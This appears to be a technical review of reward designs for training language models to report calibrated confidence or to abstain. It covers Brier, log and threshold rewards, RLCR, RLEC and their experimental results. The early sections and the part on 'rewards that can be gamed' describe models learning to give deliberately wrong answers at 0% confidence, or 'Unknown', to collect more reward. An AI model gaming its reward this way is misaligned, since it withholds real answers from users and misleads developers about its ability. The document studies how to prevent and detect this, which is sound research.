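This expected reward is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.25, an honest attempt loses 0.125 on average, so the model does better by giving up. With a Brier weight of k > 1, the break-even point is p = 1 − 1/k. At a weight of 4, the model would get a higher expected reward by failing every question it has less than a 75% chance of getting right.

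If the reward is a bonus of 1 for a correct answer plus an unscaled log score, an honest model's expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which crosses zero at p ≈ 0.648. A deliberate error at 0% confidence earns 0 under every reward in the table.

| Reward | Honest answer at p = 0.3 | Honest answer at p = 0.7 | A deliberate error pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | −0.21 | −0.21 | p is below 1 |
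| Log alone | −0.61 | −0.61 | p is below 1 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.49 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.12 | 0.28 | p is below 0.5 |
| Correctness + log | −0.31 | 0.09 | p is below 0.648 |

A developer can still use the log score safely by limiting the range of confidences and shrinking the log term. If the lowest confidence the reward recognizes is m and the log term has weight k, a right answer at m pays 1 + k ln m and a wrong one pays k ln(1 − m). The first is at least as large as the second if

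k ≤ 1 ÷ ln((1 − m) ÷ m)

For confidences clipped to between 1% and 99%, k can be at most about 0.22. For a range of 0.1% to 99.9%, the limit is about 0.14.

### Results with RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and, in a separate run, on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence. They sampled 32 responses per question and used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They also gave a format reward the same weight as the calibration reward.

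They compared RLCR with correctness-only training and with a more compute-intensive method in which a second 7B model is trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The last two columns show averages over datasets outside the training domain, six for the HotpotQA runs and five for the mathematics runs.

| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
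|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | Correctness, then classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
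| Mathematics | RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR cut ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. In mathematics, it calibrated the model as well as the classifier did but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers closed that gap by first training the model to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They added this warm-up because the model's own analyses of mathematics problems had been generic.

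The warm-up hurt accuracy in other domains because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer, apparently a habit from mathematics. Adding one line to the prompt telling it not to do this on non-mathematical questions raised accuracy from 43.8% to 49.8%.

RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. Its ECE of 0.21 was less than half that of correctness-only training, but seven times its own ECE on HotpotQA. The model's confidences were also less consistent. If only one of several competing answers can be right, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1. When the model answered the same question many times, its stated confidences in the competing answers added up to about 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other datasets.

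The improvement came mainly from the reward rather than the written analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis at test time lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

The gains were less even for other starting models. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. AUROC reached only 0.58 for both models, so their confidence still did little to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

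### The cost in accuracy

The theorem behind RLCR implies that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy at the optimum, but real training stops short of the optimum. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems and found that RLCR's accuracy on mathematics tests was 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points lower than that of correctness-only training. The largest gap was for a Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, found that changing the weight of the Brier term generally improved either accuracy or calibration and worsened the other.

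The shape of the reward may explain part of this. Under correctness-only training, raising the probability of a correct answer, p, by 0.05 adds 0.05 to the expected reward on any question. Under RLCR, a model that states its confidence as p receives p² on average, so going from 0.05 to 0.10 adds only 0.0075, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.0925. Better answers always increase the expected reward, but on hard questions the increase is small enough that noise in training could hide it.

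### Experiments with rewards that can be gamed

Damani and colleagues first tested the log version on a task designed to expose its weakness. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and has to predict the next draw. It can also answer −1, which is always wrong, and report 0% confidence. After training with correctness plus Brier, Qwen2.5-7B was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. After training with correctness plus an unscaled log score, it answered −1 almost every time. This is expected, since few of these draws can be predicted with a probability above the break-even point of 0.648.

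The same log reward did not cause a collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both somewhat worse than with the Brier version. It therefore remained unclear whether deliberate errors were a problem in practice or only in theory.

Tan and colleagues found that they can be a practical problem. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct on four datasets: BigMath, the harder DeepMath-103K, HotpotQA, and a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question. In this version, easy questions keep both paragraphs needed for the answer, medium ones keep one, and hard ones keep neither. They also trained Qwen 3 (4B) on two of the datasets and Gemma 4 (E2B) Instruct on one. The models gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, which the reward converted to a probability between 1/202 and 201/202. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 after training.

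| Reward | BigMath, easy | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 95.4% | 32.3% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier alone or log alone | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Correctness + log | 93.9% | 27.5% | almost 0 | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 95.3% | 31.9% | almost 0 | 53.0% | 9.6% |
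| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 95.0% | 31.4% | 40.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 95.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

The two pure scores destroyed accuracy on every dataset. The rewards with too small a bonus reduced accuracy more on harder questions. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term removed 16% of the correct answers to easy questions, 45% to medium questions and 54% to hard questions. The unscaled log term removed 68%, 85% and 90%, respectively. Some of the trained models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

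Scaling down the log term prevented this. Its weight of 0.19 is 1 ÷ ln 202, just low enough that a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one at every confidence the models could state. Accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

The break-even point shows when giving up yields more reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it. With the doubled Brier term, accuracy on hard BigMath questions hardly changed, even though the model got only about a third of them right. On DeepMath, the same reward made accuracy collapse even on the easy questions, 53% of which the model could learn to answer under the correctness-only reward. Sampling is a likely factor, because GRPO can reinforce only the responses a model produces, so a model that rarely gives up may never learn that doing so yields more reward. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions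 to future work.

Selective failure is easy to miss because overall accuracy can rise during training while the model stops trying to answer its hardest questions. A developer can check for it by measuring accuracy at each difficulty level and comparing the results with those from a run that rewards only correctness. Answers such as "Unknown" at 0% confidence are also a sign, although some developers may want a model to abstain on such questions.

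### Rewards that lean toward over- or underconfidence

Among rewards that cannot be gamed, the choice of weight function still affects which mistakes are penalized more. Tan and colleagues order a set of these rewards from those that penalize overconfidence lightly to those that penalize underconfidence lightly. All the confidence-dependent ones have the same best report, c = p, so this difference matters only when a model reports a confidence other than p.

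The loss from a misreport adds up the weights between p and c. If the weights rise with confidence, overshooting p by 20 points costs more than undershooting it by 20 points. If they fall, undershooting costs more. RLCR is in the middle because Brier weights are constant. The "Overconfidence-k" rewards have weights proportional to 1 ÷ (1/k + c), which fall as c rises, and the "Underconfidence-k" rewards have the mirror image, 1 ÷ (1/k + 1 − c). At the underconfident end is a hybrid that pays c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It behaves like half of the RLCR reward at low confidence and like the log reward at high confidence. Correctness-only training, which has no weights at all, is the limit at the overconfident end. These are the losses for an answer with p = 0.7:

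| Reward | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The researchers measured bias as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. The models' biases mostly followed the predicted order. Models trained with Overconfidence-1000 were slightly less overconfident than those trained only for correctness, while RLCR and the hybrid produced well-calibrated models on BigMath. The same trend appeared across the other datasets and models, except for Qwen 3 on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the required format.

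These results do not isolate the effect of the lean, because the size of the losses changes with it. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a 20-point error about a tenth as much as RLCR does. A model that starts out overconfident may stay that way simply because such a weak reward does little to correct any error.

The hybrid also lowered accuracy, which the theorem does not rule out. On medium DeepMath questions its accuracy was 22.6%, against 39.4% for correctness-only training, even though deliberate errors never increase the reward under the hybrid. It rewards effort on hard questions less than RLCR does. An honest answer with p = 0.4 receives 0.09 under the hybrid and 0.16 under RLCR. This difference may have slowed learning, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

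### Separating the two signals

Developers can also prevent deliberate errors by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence. The model then gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose, even under a pure proper score, because the calibration reward never reinforces the answer tokens. Developers also do not need to find a safe bonus.

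Damani and colleagues tried a two-stage version of this. They started from their correctness-trained HotpotQA model and applied the Brier reward only to the uncertainty analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was just 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. The Brier score was 0.24, which is what a model with this accuracy would get by stating 62% every time. The training therefore corrected the model's average confidence but did very little to make its confidence higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones.

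This weak result may be due to starting from a model trained only for correctness. The researchers suggest that this training had made the model's outputs less varied, which would give reinforcement learning fewer distinct responses to learn from. They also suggest that learning both tasks together helps with each. Separate training can produce good discrimination in other settings. The log-trained trivia models, for example, reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91. A fairer test would apply each reward to its own part of the response from the start of training.

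Ma and colleagues also argue for separation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Tan and colleagues describe its confidence reward as minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. An absolute difference from the single outcome y normally pulls the model toward certainty, and using a smoothed measure instead removes much of that pull. The best report is the measure's median, which is p if the measure equals p exactly but can differ from p if the measure is noisy. For example, suppose the measure were the share of right answers in a group of eight. With p = 0.05, all eight would be wrong about two thirds of the time, so the median would be 0 and the model would do best to state 0%. Tan and colleagues therefore classify the reward as not proper.

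### Confidence margins

In RLCM (reinforcement learning with confidence margin), Wang and colleagues reward the model for widening the gap in confidence between good and bad stages of its reasoning, without requiring that confidence match correctness. The confidence comes from a probe of the model's internal state and is not verbalized.

During training, the method cuts each chain of reasoning at several points and makes the model answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of right answers shows how promising that point is, and the probe learns to predict this share through a log loss. The probe's updates do not alter the model. The reward for the full response is 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus a weighted margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence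 at the other points.

The researchers started from a 7B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was 61.8% with RLCM, 62.1% with correctness-only GRPO and 61.0% with RLCR, and ECE was 0.091, 0.130 and 0.189 respectively. However, RLCR differed from the other two in both its training method and how its confidence was measured, because confidence was taken from a written number for RLCR and from a probe for the others.

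A second experiment used the same probe for every variant, so it shows the effect of the reward more clearly. The table lists the ECE on two sets of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on OlympiadBench.

| Calibration reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, final answer only | 0.224 | 0.317 | 0.200 |
| Brier, at intermediate points | 0.064 | 0.171 | 0.100 |
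| Margin, at intermediate points (RLCM) | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.068 |

Most of the improvement came from scoring the intermediate points, and replacing the Brier score with the margin added a smaller gain. The margin is not a proper score, since it always rewards higher confidence at good points and lower confidence at bad ones. RLCM's confidence stays on a probability scale because the probe is trained with log loss. If a developer applied the margin directly to written confidence, nothing would keep that confidence on a probability scale.

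### Confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee's RL-ARC still has the model write its confidence, but as two numbers, the usual c for the answer and r for the reasoning that led to it. It subtracts a further penalty from the RLCR reward. For a right answer, the penalty is proportional to (c − r)², which encourages the two numbers to agree. For a wrong answer, it is proportional to r², which encourages low confidence in the reasoning.

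| Model | Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B (distilled) | RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
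| Llama-8B (distilled) | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

RL-ARC did better than RLCR in every column, and its largest gains in calibration were outside mathematics. Lee and Lee attribute this to the model taking the quality of its reasoning into account. The formula suggests a simpler explanation, because the added penalty makes the reward improper for c. If both penalties have the same weight λ, the best r for any given c is pc. Substituting this into the expected reward and maximizing over c gives

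c = p ÷ [1 + λp(1 − p)]

The best report is below p for every p strictly between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a model with p = 0.7 should state about 58%. With λ = 0.1 it should state about 69%, so the size of the shift depends heavily on λ. The model still gains nothing from deliberate errors, because the expected reward at the best report, p² ÷ [1 + λp(1 − p)], rises with p.

Lowering stated confidence would reduce ECE in any model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, even if the model had learned nothing about its reasoning. A uniform downward shift does not change AUROC, so AUROC gives some evidence of whether the model learned more than to lower its confidence. Outside mathematics, AUROC was the same for RL-ARC and RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B (0.54) and on the Llama model (0.64), and it rose only from 0.66 to 0.69 on Qwen3-8B. Most of the calibration gain outside mathematics may therefore have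 come from stating lower confidence overall.

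## Threshold rewards for answering or abstaining

Sometimes a developer only needs a model to answer when it is reliable enough and otherwise say "I don't know", without stating a confidence. A threshold reward trains this decision directly by giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the developer or user requires. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed it for scoring benchmarks, with t and the penalty written into each question. Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties to discourage guessing.

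A model that answers is right with probability p, so it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when p is above t. The table shows this for an answer with p = 0.8.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected reward for answering at p = 0.8 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | answer |
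| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | abstain |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would set the threshold at two thirds. Deliberate errors are never worthwhile when t is above 0, because a wrong answer earns less than abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the 2026 version of this work, uses an equivalent scale of 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from every reward and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale to the first without changing the best choice at any threshold. The conversion does change the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which matters when training mixes thresholds. At t = 0.9, the gap is 10 on the first scale and 1 on the second.

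Stating the rule in the prompt has some effect even without training. The 2026 study tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the factual questions of SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as t rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report a weaker effect on mathematics, medical and science questions, where leading models almost never abstained even when warned of severe penalties.

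### What one threshold leaves out

With t fixed at 0.75, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering when p is 0.76 and also when p is 0.99. The reward gives it no reason to distinguish the two cases, and a reader who sees an answer can infer only that p was probably above 0.75. In terms of weight functions, a single threshold puts all the weight at one point. If the model stated a confidence c and software answered on its behalf whenever c was above t, every c on the same side of t as p would get the same reward, so the reward would be proper but not strictly proper.

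A fixed threshold also suits only users who want that level of confidence. Someone drafting quiz questions may accept answers at 50% confidence, but someone checking a drug dose needs more. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that if a benchmark question doesn't state the threshold, no model is best for everyone unless it is always right.

### Training with a fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train models on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark, with another language model grading the answers. The rewards were 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which correspond to t = 0.5. They also tried other rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns a and the other two rewards stay the same, the threshold is (1 + a)/2, so they in effect compared four thresholds. The table gives results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with access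 to retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| −1 | 0 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

Abstention rose with the threshold, as the theory predicts. When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the model stopped abstaining. Raising the threshold from there to t = 0.5 halved the wrong answers and reduced the right ones by about four points. In the last row, the model was probably still answering many questions below its threshold, since a model that answered only when p was above 0.75 should be right well over 75% of the time.

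Wei and colleagues conclude that, of the three rewards that allow abstention, the neutral one, which gives 0 for abstaining, is the best. But they judge every model by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the neutral reward. When both models are scored with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, the model trained with that reward does slightly better than the neutral one (0.52 per question against 0.49). When both are scored with −0.5 for abstaining, the model trained with that reward does slightly worse than the neutral one (0.23 against 0.25).

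The tendency to abstain carried over to three other question-answering datasets and, more weakly, to school mathematics, where wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% with no loss of accuracy. Abstaining led to a greater loss of right answers when the model had to rely on memory. Without retrieved documents, Qwen2.5-7B cut its wrong answers on CRAG from 48.1% to 8.7%, but its right answers also fell, from 30.6% to 24.9%.

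Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty in a method called Reinforced Hesitation. A penalty of λ sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). On logic puzzles, models trained with high penalties abstained more often than those trained with low ones, and each model outperformed the others at the penalty it was trained on. A developer whose users have different needs would have to train and keep several such models.

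### Averaging over thresholds

One way to cover every threshold is to have the model state c and let software apply the threshold afterwards, answering if c is at least t. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive a reward for c by averaging the threshold reward over all the values that t might take. (Experimenters use a similar random draw to pay people for stating probabilities.)

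The derivation is shortest on a third scale, where a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and abstaining 0. This is the original reward multiplied by 1 − t. An answer then earns y − t. A model that states c answers at every threshold from 0 up to c, and if all thresholds are equally likely its average reward is

∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cy − c². Since y is 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the expression can be rewritten as

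y − (c − y)²

This is the RLCR reward. Its bonus for correct answers comes straight out of the integral.

The derivation also shows why honest reporting maximizes expected reward. Suppose p is 0.7. If the model raised c from 70% to 80%, it would also answer at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, where each answer loses t − p on average. If it lowered c to 60%, it would abstain at thresholds between 0.6 and 0.7, where answering has a positive expected reward. Expected reward is therefore highest at c = p, and Tan and colleagues prove that this holds for any positive weighting of the thresholds.

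With a weight w(t) on each threshold, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ (1 − t) w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ t w(t) dt

Here w is the same weight function that distinguishes the log score from the Brier score. A constant w(t) = 2 gives RLCR. The log score's weights, 1/[t(1 − t)], make the first integral infinite at 0, so Wu and colleagues leave out thresholds below a small ε and above 1 − ε. The result, after scaling so that the highest reward is 1, is

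f(c) = ln(c/ε) ÷ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

g(c) = ln((1 − c)/(1 − ε)) ÷ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

with c clipped to the same range. Apart from a constant, this is a correctness bonus of 1 plus a log score with weight 1/ln((1 − ε)/ε), exactly the largest weight that is safe from deliberate errors. It is harsher than RLCR at the top of the scale. With ε = 0.01, stating 99% instead of 90% costs a wrong answer another 0.50, compared with 0.17 under RLCR.

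The scale of the threshold reward matters as much as the choice of thresholds. Averaging the original version, with its penalty of t/(1 − t), evenly over all thresholds gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This is the Brier–log hybrid from the experiments by Tan and colleagues. High thresholds dominate the average because their penalties are so large.

### Stated confidence trained this way

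Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on mathematics problems with both the even and the log-like weightings. They tested it on two sets of AIME competition problems and on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 harder problems. They measured calibration with smECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

| Training reward | Accuracy, BeyondAIME | AUROC, BeyondAIME | smECE, BeyondAIME | smECE, AIME 2024 | smECE, AIME 2025 |
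|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Even weighting (RLCR reward) | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Log-like weighting | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Both rewards greatly improved calibration without lowering accuracy on BeyondAIME. GPT-5, which the researchers prompted for a confidence but didn't train further, had an smECE of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.71 there, with far higher accuracy (68.0%). The even weighting discriminated better than the log-like one on all three sets. But the researchers trained the even weighting with PPO and the log-like one with GRPO, which they found more stable for that reward, so the weighting may not be the only cause of the difference.

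The reward prediction that PPO learns as a by-product also worked well as a confidence estimate. On BeyondAIME, its smECE was 0.06, lower than that of any stated confidence.

The researchers also tested the mathematics-trained models on SimpleQA, where calibration transferred only partly, although they describe it as a skill that transfers to new subjects. With the even weighting, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, so the model had become somewhat better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its stated confidence was still poorly calibrated, even though smECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The model got only 5.8% of the questions right, and its Brier score was 0.34, whereas always stating 6% would have scored about 0.05.

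In a further experiment, the model stated a confidence for each step of its written solution, although the training data labeled only the final answer as right or wrong. The researchers combined the step confidences into one number and applied the evenly weighted reward to it. Multiplying them let the model be overconfident in every step of a wrong solution, since ten steps at 80% give an overall confidence of only 11%. With the lowest step confidence used instead, the model had to mark at least one step as doubtful to give a wrong solution a low overall confidence. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, this version reached an AUROC of 0.79 for steps, against 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model.

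### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method, in which they drew a random t for each training question, gave the model its value, and applied the original threshold reward with GRPO. The model should have learned to answer freely at a threshold of 10% and cautiously at 90%, but its rates of abstention and error hardly varied with the stated threshold. It abstained too often at t = 0, where it should always answer, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the noise of training on so many thresholds at once. Mohamadi and colleagues had argued that one model lacks the capacity to handle every penalty.

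He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reproduced the failure and traced it to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. In a group with only two different rewards, the division removes the size of the gap between them. If a share s of the responses earn the higher reward, the advantages are always

√((1 − s)/s) for the higher and −√(s/(1 − s)) for the lower

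Suppose two of eight responses abstain, earning 0, and the other six are wrong. Each wrong answer earns −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. Before division by the standard deviation of the eight rewards, the advantage of abstaining is 0.75 at t = 0.5 and 6.75 at t = 0.9. After division, it is 1.73 at both thresholds.

In a group of one answer and one abstention, division gives the better response an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the penalty. The answer is the better response with probability p, so on average training favors answering when p is above 0.5, regardless of t. Without the division, the advantage of answering is ½ when the answer is right and −½ × t/(1 − t) when it is wrong, so the average is positive exactly when p is above t.

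Groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the signal. With four right, two wrong and two abstaining, the average reward is 0.25 at t = 0.5, so training discourages abstaining. At t = 0.9 the average is −1.75, so training encourages it, whether or not rewards are divided by the group's standard deviation. This may be why abstention still varied across the TruthRL runs, which used standard GRPO but gave each model only one threshold to learn. In the experiments by He and colleagues, such mixed groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group size to 16 did not help.

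Their method, RLEC (reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets), drops the division and subtracts only the group average. Without the division, a few questions with high thresholds can dominate an update, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is the same for every response to a question, so the rule "answer if p exceeds t" still holds for any b.

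| b | Right at t = 0.5 | Wrong at t = 0.5 | Right at t = 0.9 | Wrong at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.90 |

In theory b does not affect the best policy, but it strongly affected what the model learned. With b = 0 the model soon behaved differently at different thresholds, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. With b = 0.5 the differences appeared only after about 400 steps, and with b = 1 they hardly appeared. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so training starts with the large penalties and ends with the stable rewards.

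He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. They set the threshold t to 0 for a tenth of the examples and otherwise drew it uniformly between 0 and 0.9. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the smaller RLEC model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Models trained with a correctness reward, with TruthRL or with the method of Wu and colleagues barely responded to the threshold.

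### RLEC against a stated confidence

He and colleagues also trained models with RLCR and withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below t. They compared the methods at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. "Shortfall" is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below t, averaged over the thresholds, with 0 counted wherever accuracy reached t. "Score" is the average reward when a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and abstaining 0. The figures pool the questions from all eight benchmarks.

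| Model | Training | Accuracy if it must answer | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B | RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| 4B | RLEC | 57.4% | 0.013 | 0.214 |
| 30B | Correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B | RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B | RLEC | 64.1% | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Neither method reduced accuracy much. At 4B, RLCR had the better score and RLEC the smaller shortfall, but the shortfall is misleading because it counts accuracy as zero wherever a model answered nothing. A model that met every target up to 0.8 and never stated 90% confidence would have a shortfall of 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.090. This is exactly RLCR's figure, which also recurs on four of the individual benchmarks. The 4B RLCR model was therefore probably too cautious at the top of the scale, not overconfident.

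At 30B, RLEC did better on both measures. Its lead in score came almost entirely from the three benchmarks of factual knowledge and document reading. RLCR scored slightly higher on two of the three mathematics benchmarks and both science benchmarks. On SimpleQA the two methods scored −0.13 and −0.31, so both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. With one training run per method, the comparison shows that a model can learn to follow a threshold about as well as software can apply one to a stated confidence, but not that either approach is better in general.

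RLEC did offer finer control over abstention. On AIME problems, its abstention rate rose fairly smoothly as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, even beyond 0.90, the highest threshold used in training. The RLCR model output only round confidence values such as 0.7 or 0.8, although its prompt allowed any number of decimals, so moving the threshold from 0.71 to 0.79 did not change its abstention rate.

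### Choosing between a threshold and a number

A threshold is the better choice when the output will be used directly and the harm from a mistake is known. If one wrong answer does as much harm as nine right ones do good, t should be 0.9, and a model trained with a fixed penalty can apply it without extra software. The model also has less to learn, since misjudging an answer's chance of being right affects its reward only when it puts the answer on the wrong side of 0.9. If different users need different levels of reliability and can say so, RLEC extends this to a threshold stated in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues concede in their 2026 study that users rarely state one, so the developer would usually have to choose it for them.

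A stated confidence is more useful than a decision to answer or abstain when several people or programs will act on the same answer, or when someone has to decide which answers to check first. Software can apply any threshold to a stated confidence afterwards, but finding out how sure a threshold-trained model is requires asking it the same question at many values of t. The model could also reply inconsistently, abstaining at 60% but answering at 80%, which cannot happen when software compares one stated number with both thresholds. Abstaining also withholds the answer, which a reader with other evidence might have recognized as right.

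## Binarized rewards

A binarized reward is a fixed prize, and the score determines only the chance of winning it. Economists developed this approach because paying people their score can distort their reports. Suppose an experimenter pays $1 minus the squared error (c − y)², and a participant's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment. The participant is risk-averse, since each extra cent matters less than the one before. If p is 0.7, the participant's best report is about 65%, because a less extreme report narrows the gap between the two possible payments.

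Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, solve this problem with a lottery:

1. The participant states c, and the experimenter then observes y.
2. The experimenter computes the squared error, (c − y)².
3. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
4. The participant wins the prize if the squared error is smaller than the number drawn.

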